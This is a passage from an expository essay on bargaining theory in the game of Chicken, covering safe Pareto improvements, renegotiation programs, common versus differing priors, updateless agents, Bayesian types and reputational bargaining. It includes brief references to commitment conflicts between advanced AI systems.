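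But making a crash less harmful can change how they play. If each player gets d from a crash, with d less than 2, then in the mixed equilibrium each goes straight with probability 1/(3 − d) and gets 6 − 4/(3 − d) on average. When d is 0, this gives the familiar 1/3 and 14/3. When d is 1, the players go straight half the time and average only 4. When d is 2, going straight is at least as good as swerving whatever the other does, and better if the other might swerve. If both therefore go straight, each gets 2, which is less than they averaged in the mixed equilibrium when a crash was more harmful. The improvement therefore depends on their continuing to bargain as if a crash were still as bad as before.

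*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the incentives the same. The players commit in advance to what they will do for each outcome of a *token game*, in which they choose actions such as writing words on pieces of paper. The token game must have the same structure as the original once the players discard any action that is always worse than another. Each player's payoffs must also be the original ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The players then have no reason to play the token game differently from the original, and they don't have to agree on what would have happened in the original.

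Chicken itself allows no such improvement. The two one-sided wins and mutual swerving are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The payoffs of these three outcomes must therefore stay at 2, 6 and 7 for each player. Any multiplier and constant that preserve these values preserve all values, so a crash must still be worth 0. The paper's theorems imply that letting players destroy some of their own payoff, or pay each other, wouldn't help either.

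An outsider can provide a way around this. Suppose the players can transfer payoffs as if they were money. They commit to swerve in the real game, which gives them a total of 12, and to make payments so that each ends up with the payoff that the two token actions would have given it. The rest goes to whoever holds a security that the players sold beforehand. The security pays 12 if the token actions would result in a crash, 3 if only one of them is to swerve, and nothing if both are. If the buyer expects the players to use the mixed equilibrium, the security is worth 8/3. At that price, each player receives an extra 4/3 and averages 6 instead of 14/3.

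The money from the sale is the same whatever the players write down, so it doesn't encourage either of them to go straight more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer can't influence the game, and that the players learn nothing from the price. Otherwise they might, for example, commit to reckless play to sell the security for more.

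### When players want to renegotiate

When players submit programs independently, each needs its own reason to include a clause that makes the outcome less bad if the programs conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when players would include one. Each player chooses the best program given its probabilistic beliefs about the others' programs, but those beliefs may be wrong and the programs may conflict.

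In one example, two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to programs. Each person prefers a different slot but would accept a third slot rather than not meet. If each expects the other's program to give in to an unconditional demand, both programs will insist on their owners' favourite slots, and no meeting will take place. A *renegotiation program* could prevent this. It contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. If the other program also renegotiates and both rules produce the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise, both programs follow their defaults.

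DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player loses nothing by turning its program into a renegotiation program if it is certain that, when renegotiation fails, the other programs will treat it exactly as they would have treated its default program. If players also prefer to renegotiate when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff, they will all use renegotiation programs.

The players still have to choose an improvement. After a crash in Chicken, one player might propose that both swerve, while the other proposes a random draw weighted in its own favour. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

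A player can safely add certain outcomes to its set. In Chicken, the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome is 2. After a crash, the first player can add every outcome that gives the second player exactly 2 and itself at least 2. The second player would have got 2 by giving way completely, so this offer doesn't reward it for refusing. If the second player makes the corresponding offer, the two sets overlap at the outcome where each player gets 2, which is the result of the random draw described above.

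The first player might not want to add mutual swerving as well. Some opponents would have accepted an outcome that gave the first player 7 and themselves 2. If they could see that the first player would also accept 6 each, they would have a reason to remove the outcome that gives them 2 from their own sets.

The main theorem generalises this example. Players can give up any program that might leave them with less than their lowest efficient payoff, and use an extended version that guarantees at least that much when all players do the same. The result requires several conditions:

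- Players can read each other's programs and know each other's payoffs, so that they have no private information to disclose.
- They are certain that others won't punish them for using programs that announce sets of outcomes.
- They are certain that others will respond to the added outcomes, if at all, only by adding outcomes of the same kind.
- When two programs have the same expected payoff, they choose the one that accepts more outcomes.
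- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the shared rule doesn't make anyone worse off.

In Chicken the guarantee is only 2, which a player could also secure by always swerving. But a player can now try for 7 and still get 2 if its opponent also tries for 7. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may get no more than this guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

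### Whether demands stay the same

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues worked on the paper, questioned several of these conditions in an April 2026 research agenda on conflicts between powerful AI systems that can make credible commitments. One doubt is whether players can be certain that others won't punish renegotiation. A player who fears exploitation might ignore the details of its opponent's program and respond only to rough signs of what the opponent is like. It might then bargain harder with anyone who seemed willing to renegotiate.

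The guaranteed fallback may encourage larger demands, because an opponent has little to lose by pressing for more. The Center suggests players might prevent this by making the fallback conditional, but hasn't yet confirmed formally that this works. It also asks whether the results hold when one player commits first, since DiGiovanni and colleagues assume all players submit their programs at the same time.

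Players might refuse a procedure that makes conflict less damaging if they expect others to respond by demanding more. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* gives an example with two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down from a damaging conflict. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to make the same demand either way, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that didn't occur.

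The Center proposes two possible requirements for keeping demands the same. Under *participation independence*, a player's demand doesn't depend on whether the other player takes part in the improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it doesn't depend on whether the player expects the other to take part. A driver who goes straight against everyone because it expects crashes to be less serious would satisfy the first requirement but not the second. The Center hasn't settled whether players need to satisfy both.

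The second requirement is especially hard for an updateless player to meet, because it chooses its demand and its renegotiation clause together, from the same prior. If it expects its opponents to have the clause, a clash is worth 2, and going straight is the better default if the other might swerve. It would keep its original demand only if its prior included enough opponents who detect a raised demand and refuse to renegotiate with whoever made it.

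## Players with different priors

An updateless player bases its demands, threats and fallback clauses on its prior. Two players who reason equally well can therefore choose policies that clash just because their priors differ. A version of Chicken with only two policies shows this.

### When to commit

Suppose each player can either commit to going straight or wait. A player who waits learns whether the other has committed, and swerves if so. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium of the original game, which is worth 14/3 to each.

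| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Wait** | 2, 7 | 14/3, 14/3 |

Let c be the probability that a player's prior gives to the other committing. Committing is worth 7(1 − c), and waiting is worth 2c + (14/3)(1 − c). Committing is better when

(7/3)(1 − c) > 2c,

which means that c is below 7/13, or about 54 percent. This is also the share of committed players in the symmetric equilibrium of the four-policy game. Because it is more than half, a player may do best to commit even if it thinks the other will probably commit too.

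If each player gets v when both wait, the threshold is (7 − v)/(9 − v). If two waiting players can be relied on to swerve, v is 6 and the threshold falls to 1/3.

If both players put c at 0.3, each expects 4.9 from committing and about 3.87 from waiting, so both commit and they crash. If both put c at 0.7, each expects 2.1 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both wait. They then average 14/3, which is more than either expected. If one player's prior is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7, the first commits and gets 7, while the second waits and gets 2. Being confident that the other player will wait therefore helps only if the other player lacks that confidence, since two confident players crash.

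A prior of 0.3 that the other player will commit is accurate if 30 percent of all players commit. Two players who commit have then been unlucky to meet. But if each player is certain that the other will wait, each expects 7, for a total of 14, while no outcome gives the two players more than 12 in total. These expectations can't come from a common prior, because they would then be averages over the same outcomes with the same weights and couldn't add up to more than 12.

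### The common prior assumption

Game theorists usually exclude this case by assuming that all players start from the same prior. Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium relies on this common prior assumption, which he notes is sometimes called the Harsanyi doctrine. To analyse games whose players know different things, John Harsanyi proposed in 1967–68 adding an imaginary chance move at the start that gives each player its private information.

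Players with a common prior can disagree only if they have different information, but Aumann counts even upbringing and genetic makeup as information. The usual defence of assuming a common prior is that two people who had always received the same information would have no basis for assigning different probabilities, so if their probabilities differ, one of them has learned something the other hasn't.

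A common prior still allows two confident players to crash, but it limits how often they do. Suppose a dealer draws one of 17 equally likely cards and tells each player only its own instruction. Seven cards have A commit and B wait, seven have the reverse, and three have both commit. Of the ten cards on which a player is told to commit, three have the same instruction for the other, so a player told to commit puts c at 0.3 and obeys. A player told to wait knows that the other has committed, so it obeys too. They crash on 3 of the 17 cards, or about 18 percent of the time.

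With a common prior, this is the highest crash rate possible if each player, whenever it commits, gives the other at most a 30 percent chance of committing too. Draws on which only A commits must be at least 7/3 times as common as draws on which both commit, and the same is true of draws on which only B commits. With different priors, players who are just as confident can crash every time.

Another defence concerns betting. Suppose A gives 90 percent to heads and B gives 90 percent to tails. A bookmaker could sell each of them a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the result they favour comes up. The bookmaker would collect 1.60 and pay out 1 whatever happened. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extend the rule against such sure losses to players in games, and find that it supports Aumann's case for correlated equilibrium with objective probabilities. But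 the loss is certain only for the two players combined. Each player expects to profit from its own ticket, and a player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to mind the combined loss.

### Objections to the assumption

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let utilities differ from person to person but not probabilities. Most of them use Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which derives both individually for each decision maker.

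People also disagree openly. Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that they give different probabilities to the same event. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* observes that disagreement is very hard to explain with a common prior but easy with different ones. One can conclude either that the assumption of a common prior is false or that most people who disagree are being irrational.

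Economists often reply that enough shared experience will remove differences in belief. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, examine this claim using two people who have different priors and see the same infinite sequence of signals. Earlier results concern people who are certain how to interpret the signals, but players of Chicken may not be. If A takes a driver's record of swerving as timidity, while B suspects a trap, the same record will move their beliefs in opposite directions.

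The assumption of a common prior is also hard to test. One could ask what A believes, what A thinks B believes, and so on up to some number of levels. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proves that in finite models, players with different priors could give the same answers as players with a common prior, as long as the different priors agree on which worlds are possible. The 17 cards illustrate the first level. When both players have been told to commit, each gives the other a 30 percent chance of committing, as the players with different priors do. Their beliefs at that moment don't show how rarely this situation would arise under a common prior.

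### Subjective correlated equilibrium

Aumann introduced correlated strategies in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) without assuming a common prior. According to Forges and Ray (2024), his main aim was to study players who base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. In a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies according to its own prior. If the players share a prior, this is an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

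Suppose a dealer in the original game of Chicken has three cards with instructions for the players. On one, both go straight. On another, A goes straight and B swerves, and on the last, B goes straight and A swerves. Each player assigns 98 percent probability to the card that lets it win and 1 percent to each of the others. A player told to go straight thinks there is only about a 1 percent chance that the other will too, so it obeys. A player told to swerve knows that the other will go straight, so it also obeys.

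Each player expects 6.88, for a total of 13.76. With a common prior, no correlated equilibrium of this game gives them a total above 10.5. But the definition doesn't restrict which card the dealer actually draws. If the dealer always draws the card that tells both players to go straight, they will crash in every game even though they are playing an equilibrium.

Aumann also proposed a stricter version, called *a posteriori equilibrium*, in which players must give a best reply even to information to which their priors assigned zero probability. An updateless player may not meet this requirement. If its prior assigns zero probability to learning that the other player has committed, every response to that news has the same expected payoff under that prior, so its policy could be to drive straight into the other player.

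Forges and Ray report a 1987 proof by Brandenburger and Dekel that a posteriori equilibrium is equivalent to correlated rationalizability. Under correlated rationalizability, a player may take any action that is best given some belief about what the others will do, as long as the actions the player expects of them can be justified in the same way. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) notes that rationalizability, unlike correlated equilibrium, doesn't require a common prior. In Chicken, each action is the best reply to one of the other player's actions, so all four outcomes are rationalizable, including the crash.

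Some games remain predictable even when players have different priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that anything can happen in this case. For example, if one action is best whatever the others do, a player who treats their choices as independent of its own will take that action under any prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that a wide class of games still has equilibria if the players' beliefs satisfy a condition called absolute continuity. In Chicken, however, the limit on how often players crash no longer holds without a common prior.

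### Choosing behind different veils

Demski accepts the common prior assumption within a single agent, such as one that chooses a policy for two labels before it knows which one it will get. He also thinks the assumption is a good approximation for people, because they have all learned a lot about much the same world over a long time.

This supports a common prior only for agents that use what they have learned. Demski compares updateless agents to people behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Each agent has to construct its own veil by deciding what to treat as unknown. It has set aside what experience taught it about the others, so it has no reason to think that they constructed the same veil.

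Suppose both players have watched a thousand games in which 60 percent of players committed. If they expect the same of each other, c is above 7/13, so both wait and average 14/3. If they ignore the games and choose from a prior of 0.3, they crash. But an updateless player doesn't have to ignore the games. Its best policy may be to wait when the record shows many commitments, just as its best policy for the urn was to follow the balls already drawn. It would ignore the record if it expected opponents to exploit a player who followed it, perhaps by committing more often where others could see them. Demski's objection is therefore strongest for information that opponents can influence. He suggests that agents might coordinate better if they constructed their veils carefully from what they had learned, but he doesn't have a theory of how to do this.

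Soto similarly concludes that updateless agents with different priors may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate, much as bargainers fail when they have different ideas of fairness. In 2024 he thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent systems would be updateless to the same degree, choose behind roughly the same veil and avoid commitment races. He also compares committing early to making a risky bet on one's prior. Agents that commit aggressively might not survive as long as more cautious ones, just as gamblers who maximise their expected wealth tend not to. But agents that always give way could lose most of their resources to those that don't.

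According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems would very likely avoid these traps. Soto disagrees, because an updateless policy is best only according to the agent's own prior, which will leave out much of what matters about complicated opponents. A commenter replied to Soto that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updating agent, since it can adopt any policy the updating agent would follow. The commenter added that several updateless agents could compare joint policies, which specify what all of them will do, using a shared rule for resolving conflicts of interest.

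A shared rule would help in Chicken, though it might not be enough. Suppose both players accept that if both wait, both should swerve. The threshold for committing then falls from 7/13 to 1/3, so a player who puts c at 0.4 would switch from committing to waiting. But a player who puts c at 0.3 still expects 4.9 from committing and only 4.8 from waiting. To prevent the crash, the rule would also have to change what the players expect of each other before either has committed.

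### Betting on a disagreement

Players can also benefit from having different priors. Suppose A and B will both see a coin toss before they act. A gives 90 percent to heads, and B gives 90 percent to tails. They agree that A will go straight and B will swerve if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Each expects

0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5,

which is more than the 6 they would each get if both swerved.

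A player prefers this agreement to mutual swerving if it assigns a probability above 80 percent to the coin landing in its favour. The agreement is also self-enforcing, because once the coin has landed, the loser gets 2 by swerving and would get 0 by going straight against the winner. Mutual swerving is not self-enforcing.

An observer who thought the coin was fair would value the agreement at only 4.5 for each player. The players receive 9 in total, compared with 12 if both swerve, so their disagreement leads them to give up 3. If they could transfer payoffs like money, they would do better to both swerve and bet 4 on the toss. The loser would still get 2, but the winner would get 10, and each would expect 9.2.

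Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what agreements of this kind look like in general. Two players with different priors jointly choose a policy for a machine that will act for them. They want a *Pareto optimal* policy, one that allows no further Pareto improvement when each player judges by its own prior. Critch proves that, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine must always choose the action that maximises

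w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂.

Here E₁ is player 1's expected payoff given what the machine has observed, and P₁ is the probability of those observations under player 1's prior, given the machine's earlier actions. E₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for player 2. A player whose prior predicted the observations better therefore receives more weight.

Suppose a machine makes both choices in Chicken and gives players A and B equal weight at first. After heads, A's weight is nine times B's. Letting A win then scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, and having both swerve scores 6, so the machine lets A win. If there were two independent tosses and each player had the same beliefs about both, two heads would make the ratio 81 to 1, while one head and one tail would make the weights equal again.

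This resembles ordinary updating on evidence, but the machine increases the weight on a player's interests as well as its beliefs. If the players have the same prior, the observations multiply both weights by the same factor, and Critch's formula reduces to a result of Harsanyi's in which the weights never change. Fixed weights can't reproduce the agreement about the coin. If A's share of the total weight is above 80 percent, the machine lets A win whichever way the coin lands. If it is below 20 percent, the machine lets B win, and between those values it has both players swerve.

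*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a cake that Alice is 90 percent sure is red and Bob is 90 percent sure is green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. Alice may regret agreeing to this when she sees a green cake, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if people will honour them after losing the bet. Updateless players would honour them for the same reason that they pay Omega after seeing heads.

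The theorem doesn't determine which starting weights to choose. A machine that ignores player 2 can be Pareto optimal, and player 2 would have no reason to agree to it. Critch also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own in response. If B has inspected the coin and A hasn't, A should treat B's confidence in tails as evidence, and may no longer want to bet. Players might also misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. Finally, the model has a sharp boundary between the machine and its surroundings. Critch warns that if others can copy or simulate the machine, its policy may leave it open to extortion in situations like Newcomb's problem.

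### Bargaining over facts one could calculate

Players can disagree about the digits of pi as well as about coins, but a disagreement about pi may only mean that one of them has done the calculation. Wei Dai's post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether an agent should honour a deal it would have made before it knew the answer. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi, finds that it is odd, and tells this to an agent that wants only paperclips. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given this agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given an agent that wants only staples control of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

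The staple maximiser now asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, each would have agreed to hand control to the other. The agreement would have given the paperclip maximiser an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

This argument doesn't require a prior that treats odd and even as equally likely. If the prior gives probability p to odd, keeping control is worth p × 10¹⁰ paperclips, and the exchange is worth (1 − p) × 10²⁰ if the other agent would do its part. The exchange is better as long as the prior probability of an even digit is more than about one in ten billion. An agent whose prior already included the digit would refuse. Dai asks how much an agent should pretend not to know, and whether it would also have to honour a deal made in ignorance of the first digit of pi, or of the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

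One commenter argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep control, because both agents know the digit and can use it in choosing a joint strategy. In the commenter's view, the other universe is impossible and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer in this one. Dai replied by imagining that Omega had explained the arrangement earlier, when the agent couldn't yet calculate the digit, and had let it rewrite its own decision procedure. At that point, it would seem right for the agent to become one that hands over control. The commenter wavered, then admitted to being confused, and Dai said he was similarly confused.

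*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a related problem in which someone must write a decision procedure before calculating the digit. A programmer who thinks odd and even equally likely would probably want the procedure to pay later, even after seeing a proof that it had lost. A commenter on Dai's post objected that, in his problem, the request for control alone reveals that the digit is odd. Another commenter thought the answer depends on how Omega chose the digit. If Omega picked its position at random, the agent should cooperate, but if Omega searched for an odd digit, its reasons would matter.

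In Dai's practical example, two people are building an AI system together and must decide how much weight to give each person's goals. They could fix the weights now, before they know how powerful the system will be or how efficiently it could serve each goal. They could let the system work out the weights later, when it knows more. Or they could follow the staple maximiser's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do. They can't use Critch's formula to choose between these options, because it takes the players' priors as given. They would first have to agree on which facts their priors should leave uncertain.

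## Private information about the players

Players in Chicken may also know things about themselves that their opponents don't, such as how badly a crash would hurt them or whether they can swerve. Economists model this as a *Bayesian game*, using the imaginary chance move that Harsanyi proposed. Here a player's *type* is its private information, rather than its policy as in the extension of Aumann's model. *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibrium for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types* (Huot and Edalat, 2023) gives a standard definition, in which each player has a set of actions, a set of possible types and a prior over everyone's types. Payoffs can depend on types as well as actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the player's types. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player does as well as it can, given the other players' strategies and what it believes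 about their types.

A strategy that assigns an action to each of a player's possible types is already a policy. An updateless player chooses this policy before learning its own type, while an ordinary player learns its type and then picks an action. Whether the two kinds of player act the same way depends on how the opponent behaves.

### Choosing before or after learning one's type

Suppose first that the opponent's strategy is fixed. Let q(t) be the prior probability that the player has type t, and let V(a, t) be the expected payoff of action a for that type. A policy f then has an expected payoff of

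Σ q(t) · V(f(t), t),

where the sum runs over the player's types. The action f(t) appears only in the term for t, so the player can maximise each term separately. The action that maximises V(a, t) is also the one it would choose after learning t. The updateless player and the ordinary player therefore agree, except perhaps about types to which the prior gives probability zero.

For example, suppose each player's payoff from a crash is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and only that player knows it. If the opponent goes straight with probability p, a player whose crash payoff is k expects 7(1 − p) + kp from going straight and 6 − 4p from swerving. Going straight is better if k is above 3 − 1/p. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player goes straight when their own k is above about 0.27, which happens about 37 percent of the time. Neither player randomises, but neither can be sure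 what the other will do. A player would choose the same cut-off before learning k as after.

The proof fails if the opponent responds to the player's whole policy, because V then also depends on f. Changing the action of one type can therefore change the payoffs of all the other types. An updateless player takes this into account, while a player that considers only its actual type doesn't.

### An opponent who may never yield

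Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), describe a game of Chicken between a player called Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first and Alice sees its move, but it has already predicted how she will respond. It may be one of two kinds. A *normal* predictor gives the best reply to Alice's policy, and a *crazy* one goes straight whatever her policy is. Alice doesn't know which kind she is facing. (The post is mainly about an agent that had never thought of the crazy kind.)

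If Alice's policy is to go straight whatever she sees, a normal predictor swerves and she wins, but she crashes into a crazy one. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor goes straight, both kinds go straight and she always yields. Let W be her payoff from winning, Y from yielding and K from crashing, and let p be the probability that the predictor is crazy. Going straight is worth (1 − p)W + pK, and yielding is worth Y. She should stay committed if

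p < (W − Y)/(W − K).

In the post, winning is worth 0, yielding −1 and crashing −10, so the threshold is 1/10. With the payoffs used here, it is 5/7, or about 71 percent. The threshold is higher here because, relative to winning, a crash is only 1.4 times as bad for Alice as yielding, compared with ten times as bad in the post.

A committed Alice who sees the predictor go straight can infer that it is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved. She then crashes even though she knows she would get 2 by swerving. If she would swerve at that point, normal predictors would foresee this and go straight too, so she would get 2 against every predictor. When p is one half, she averages 3.5 by committing, but she crashes in half of her games.

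Macé and colleagues also count predictors as crazy if they go straight by mistake or because they wrongly expected Alice to swerve. The researchers admit that a truly crazy predictor may be unlikely in Chicken. But in other bargaining problems, the opponent may have committed itself because of a view about fairness, and it would be just as unresponsive. Evolution might also have given some opponents a preference for crashing.

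Alice's estimate of p therefore depends on what she thinks produced her opponents. If she gave the two kinds equal probability, she would yield under the post's payoffs but stay committed under those used here. Macé and colleagues consider this rule unrealistic and think it somewhat more realistic to ask what kinds of strategy evolution would have produced.

The 5/7 threshold comes from comparing only two policies, always going straight and always yielding. Alice can do better if she can randomise and normal predictors can foresee her probabilities. She could go straight whenever the predictor swerves, and slightly more than 5/7 of the time when it goes straight. A normal predictor would then get less than 2 by going straight, so it would still swerve. Alice would get 7 against normal predictors and about 4/7 against crazy ones, which is better than always going straight whenever p is above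 zero.

If p is above 7/15, the partial resistance described earlier, which crashes into a committed opponent only about one time in seven, is better still, and it beats yielding until p reaches 14/15. An updateless player that expects many stubborn opponents therefore has several options between crashing into all of them and yielding to everyone.

### A player that may not mind a crash

The opponent can also be uncertain about the player's type. Suppose that the player is *tough* with probability 0.2, in which case it gets 3 instead of 0 from a crash, and is otherwise *ordinary*, with the usual payoffs. The opponent knows the player's policy but not its type. A tough player should always go straight, since this gets it 3 rather than 2 if the opponent goes straight and 7 rather than 6 if the opponent swerves.

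One policy is to go straight only when tough. The opponent then faces a 20 percent chance that the player will go straight. This is below the threshold of 1/3, so a responding opponent goes straight. The player gets 3 when tough and 2 when ordinary, an average of 2.2. If the player goes straight as both types, the opponent swerves and the player always gets 7.

Both of these outcomes are Bayesian Nash equilibria. If the opponent is sure to go straight, the player's best policy is to go straight only when tough. If the opponent is sure to swerve, the best policy is to go straight whether tough or ordinary. A player with a visible policy can choose between the two outcomes. A policy of swerving when ordinary lowers the player's payoff when tough by 4, because the opponent then goes straight and the tough player crashes instead of winning.

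Now let c be the chance that the opponent never yields. Always going straight gets the player an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 against such an opponent, so the policy is worth

7(1 − c) + 0.6c = 7 − 6.4c.

Going straight only when tough yields 2.2 against either kind of opponent, so always going straight is better when c is below 0.75. The threshold was 5/7, or about 0.71, when every crash had a payoff of 0. It rises only slightly because toughness makes crashes less harmful, which raises the payoffs of both policies.

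The ordinary type can also bluff by going straight slightly more than one time in six. The player then goes straight just over a third of the time overall, so a responding opponent swerves.

| Policy | Against a responding opponent | Against one that never yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Always straight** | 7 | 0.6 |
| **Straight only when tough** | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Bluff one time in six when ordinary** | about 6.33 | about 1.93 |

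Bluffing is the best of the three policies when c is between 1/3 and about 0.94. A player that chose after learning its type couldn't maintain this policy. If more than a third of opponents never yield, and only they would go straight, the ordinary type does better by always swerving. Responding opponents who foresaw this would go straight, and the player would get 2.2 again. An updateless player can keep bluffing because it chose the policy for both types together.

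### Stubborn and timid bargainers

These calculations assume that some opponents can see the player's policy. If nobody can see anyone's policy, a few stubborn or timid players make little difference to one-shot Chicken. Suppose 20 percent of players always go straight and the rest are flexible and use a mixed equilibrium. The flexible players then go straight 1/6 of the time, so the overall rate of going straight is still 1/3 and each flexible player's average payoff is still 14/3. If 20 percent always swerve instead, the flexible players go straight 5/12 of the time, and the overall rate is again 1/3.

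Stubborn types matter much more when bargaining takes time, because flexible players can imitate them. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys the research on this, which began with Roger Myerson's 1991 result about two patient players who take turns making offers. If one of them has even a small chance of being a type that insists on a certain share, that player can expect nearly that share. The other player can't wait indefinitely for a concession, because each refusal makes it more likely that its opponent really is stubborn.

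In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul allow both players to be stubborn. In the simplest version, two players must divide a sum of money, but their demands add up to more than the total. Either can give in at any moment, but stubborn players never do, and the money loses value with delay. This is a war of attrition, a slow form of Chicken in which the losses from a crash build up gradually.

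Suppose both players demand 0.6, both discount the future at 10 percent a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn. A player loses 0.04 a year by waiting, because waiting delays the 0.4 it could get by giving in. If the other gives in first, it gets 0.2 more than it would have by giving in. Each must therefore give in at a rate of 0.2 a year to keep the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. As time passes without agreement, each becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn, and after about 23 years every flexible player has given in. A flexible player expects 0.4, the same as from giving in immediately, so delay destroys a fifth of the total value.

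A small difference in reputation can have a large effect. If the first player's chance of being stubborn is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the second gives in immediately half the time, and a flexible first player has an expected payoff of 0.5. Demanding less also helps a player. If both chances are 1 percent and the first player demands 0.5 while the second demands 0.6, the second gives in immediately about 60 percent of the time. If the chances fall to one in a million, this rises to about 94 percent. The player with the smaller demand loses less by waiting, because it is delaying an offer of 0.4 and loses 0.04 a year, while its opponent is delaying an offer of 0.5 and loses 0.05. To keep the first player indifferent, the second therefore has to give in at a slower rate than the first, so the second player's reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly.

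Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubborn players become very rare. If there are enough kinds of stubborn player, two equally patient players then get about half each. Rare stubborn players can therefore determine which division to expect, which they can't do in one-shot Chicken. But the result depends on where stubbornness comes from. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a later model in which stubborn players choose their own demands and almost any division is possible in equilibrium. An updateless bargainer whose policy is never to give in is stubborn by choice, and if many players made that choice, stubbornness would no longer be rare.

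If some players are timid, others might demand more in the hope of meeting one. *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining* (Kambe, 2013) studies a *chicken type* that gives in as soon as it finds that the two demands conflict, provided the offer meets its minimum. If neither player gives in, both pay a cost d to start formal bargaining, where the smaller demand determines the shares.

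The outcome depends on the order of demands. If only the second player may be timid, with probability below one half, the first player doesn't demand more than usual. A higher demand would gain from a timid opponent, but a rational opponent would undercut it and win the formal bargaining. If the first player may be timid, the second can exploit this without risk of being undercut, and the demands conflict when d is small enough.

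Suppose d is 0.02, the first player is timid with probability 0.2, and a timid player accepts any offer of at least 0.1. The first player demands about 0.54 and the second demands 0.9. The first player gets 0.1 if it is timid and about 0.52 after costs if it isn't. It would get 0.51 if nobody were ever timid, so a player who isn't timid can gain from the suspicion that it is. The possibility of timidity also raises the second player's average from 0.49 to about 0.53.

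Kambe also considers a simultaneous game in which both players lose everything if their demands conflict, as in a crash in Chicken. If one player may be timid, the demands are compatible in every pure equilibrium that gives that player a positive share. The risk of losing everything outweighs the possible gain from exploiting a timid opponent, unless timidity is common.

### Disclosing information on conditions

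Some conflicts happen only because a player can't show what type it is. For example, the player that goes straight only when tough averages 2.2, and its responding opponent averages 5.6. If a tough player could prove its toughness, the opponent would swerve against it, and the averages would rise to 3 and 6. An opponent that received no proof would infer that the player was ordinary. Economists call this *unravelling*: players with favourable information disclose it, so opponents can infer the types of those that don't.

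Unravelling can fail if a player's proof also reveals information that could harm that player. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed its army would discover which.

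Suppose a strong country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the chance that country 2 is strong is 25 percent. Country 1's best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. A strong one fights and expects 0.6, leaving country 1 with an expected 0.2. Offering 0.6 would always prevent war, but country 1 would keep only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would expect from fighting every time. A strong country 2 won't admit inspectors, because country 1 would then attack its weak point.

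DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. After learning its type, each player submits a *device*, which reads the other players' devices, then chooses an action and which players to show the player's type to. Disclosure is verifiable, so a device can withhold a type but can't misstate it. Country 2 could then admit inspectors only if country 1's device commits to offering a strong country 0.7 and to leaving the weak point alone. When country 2 is strong, each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

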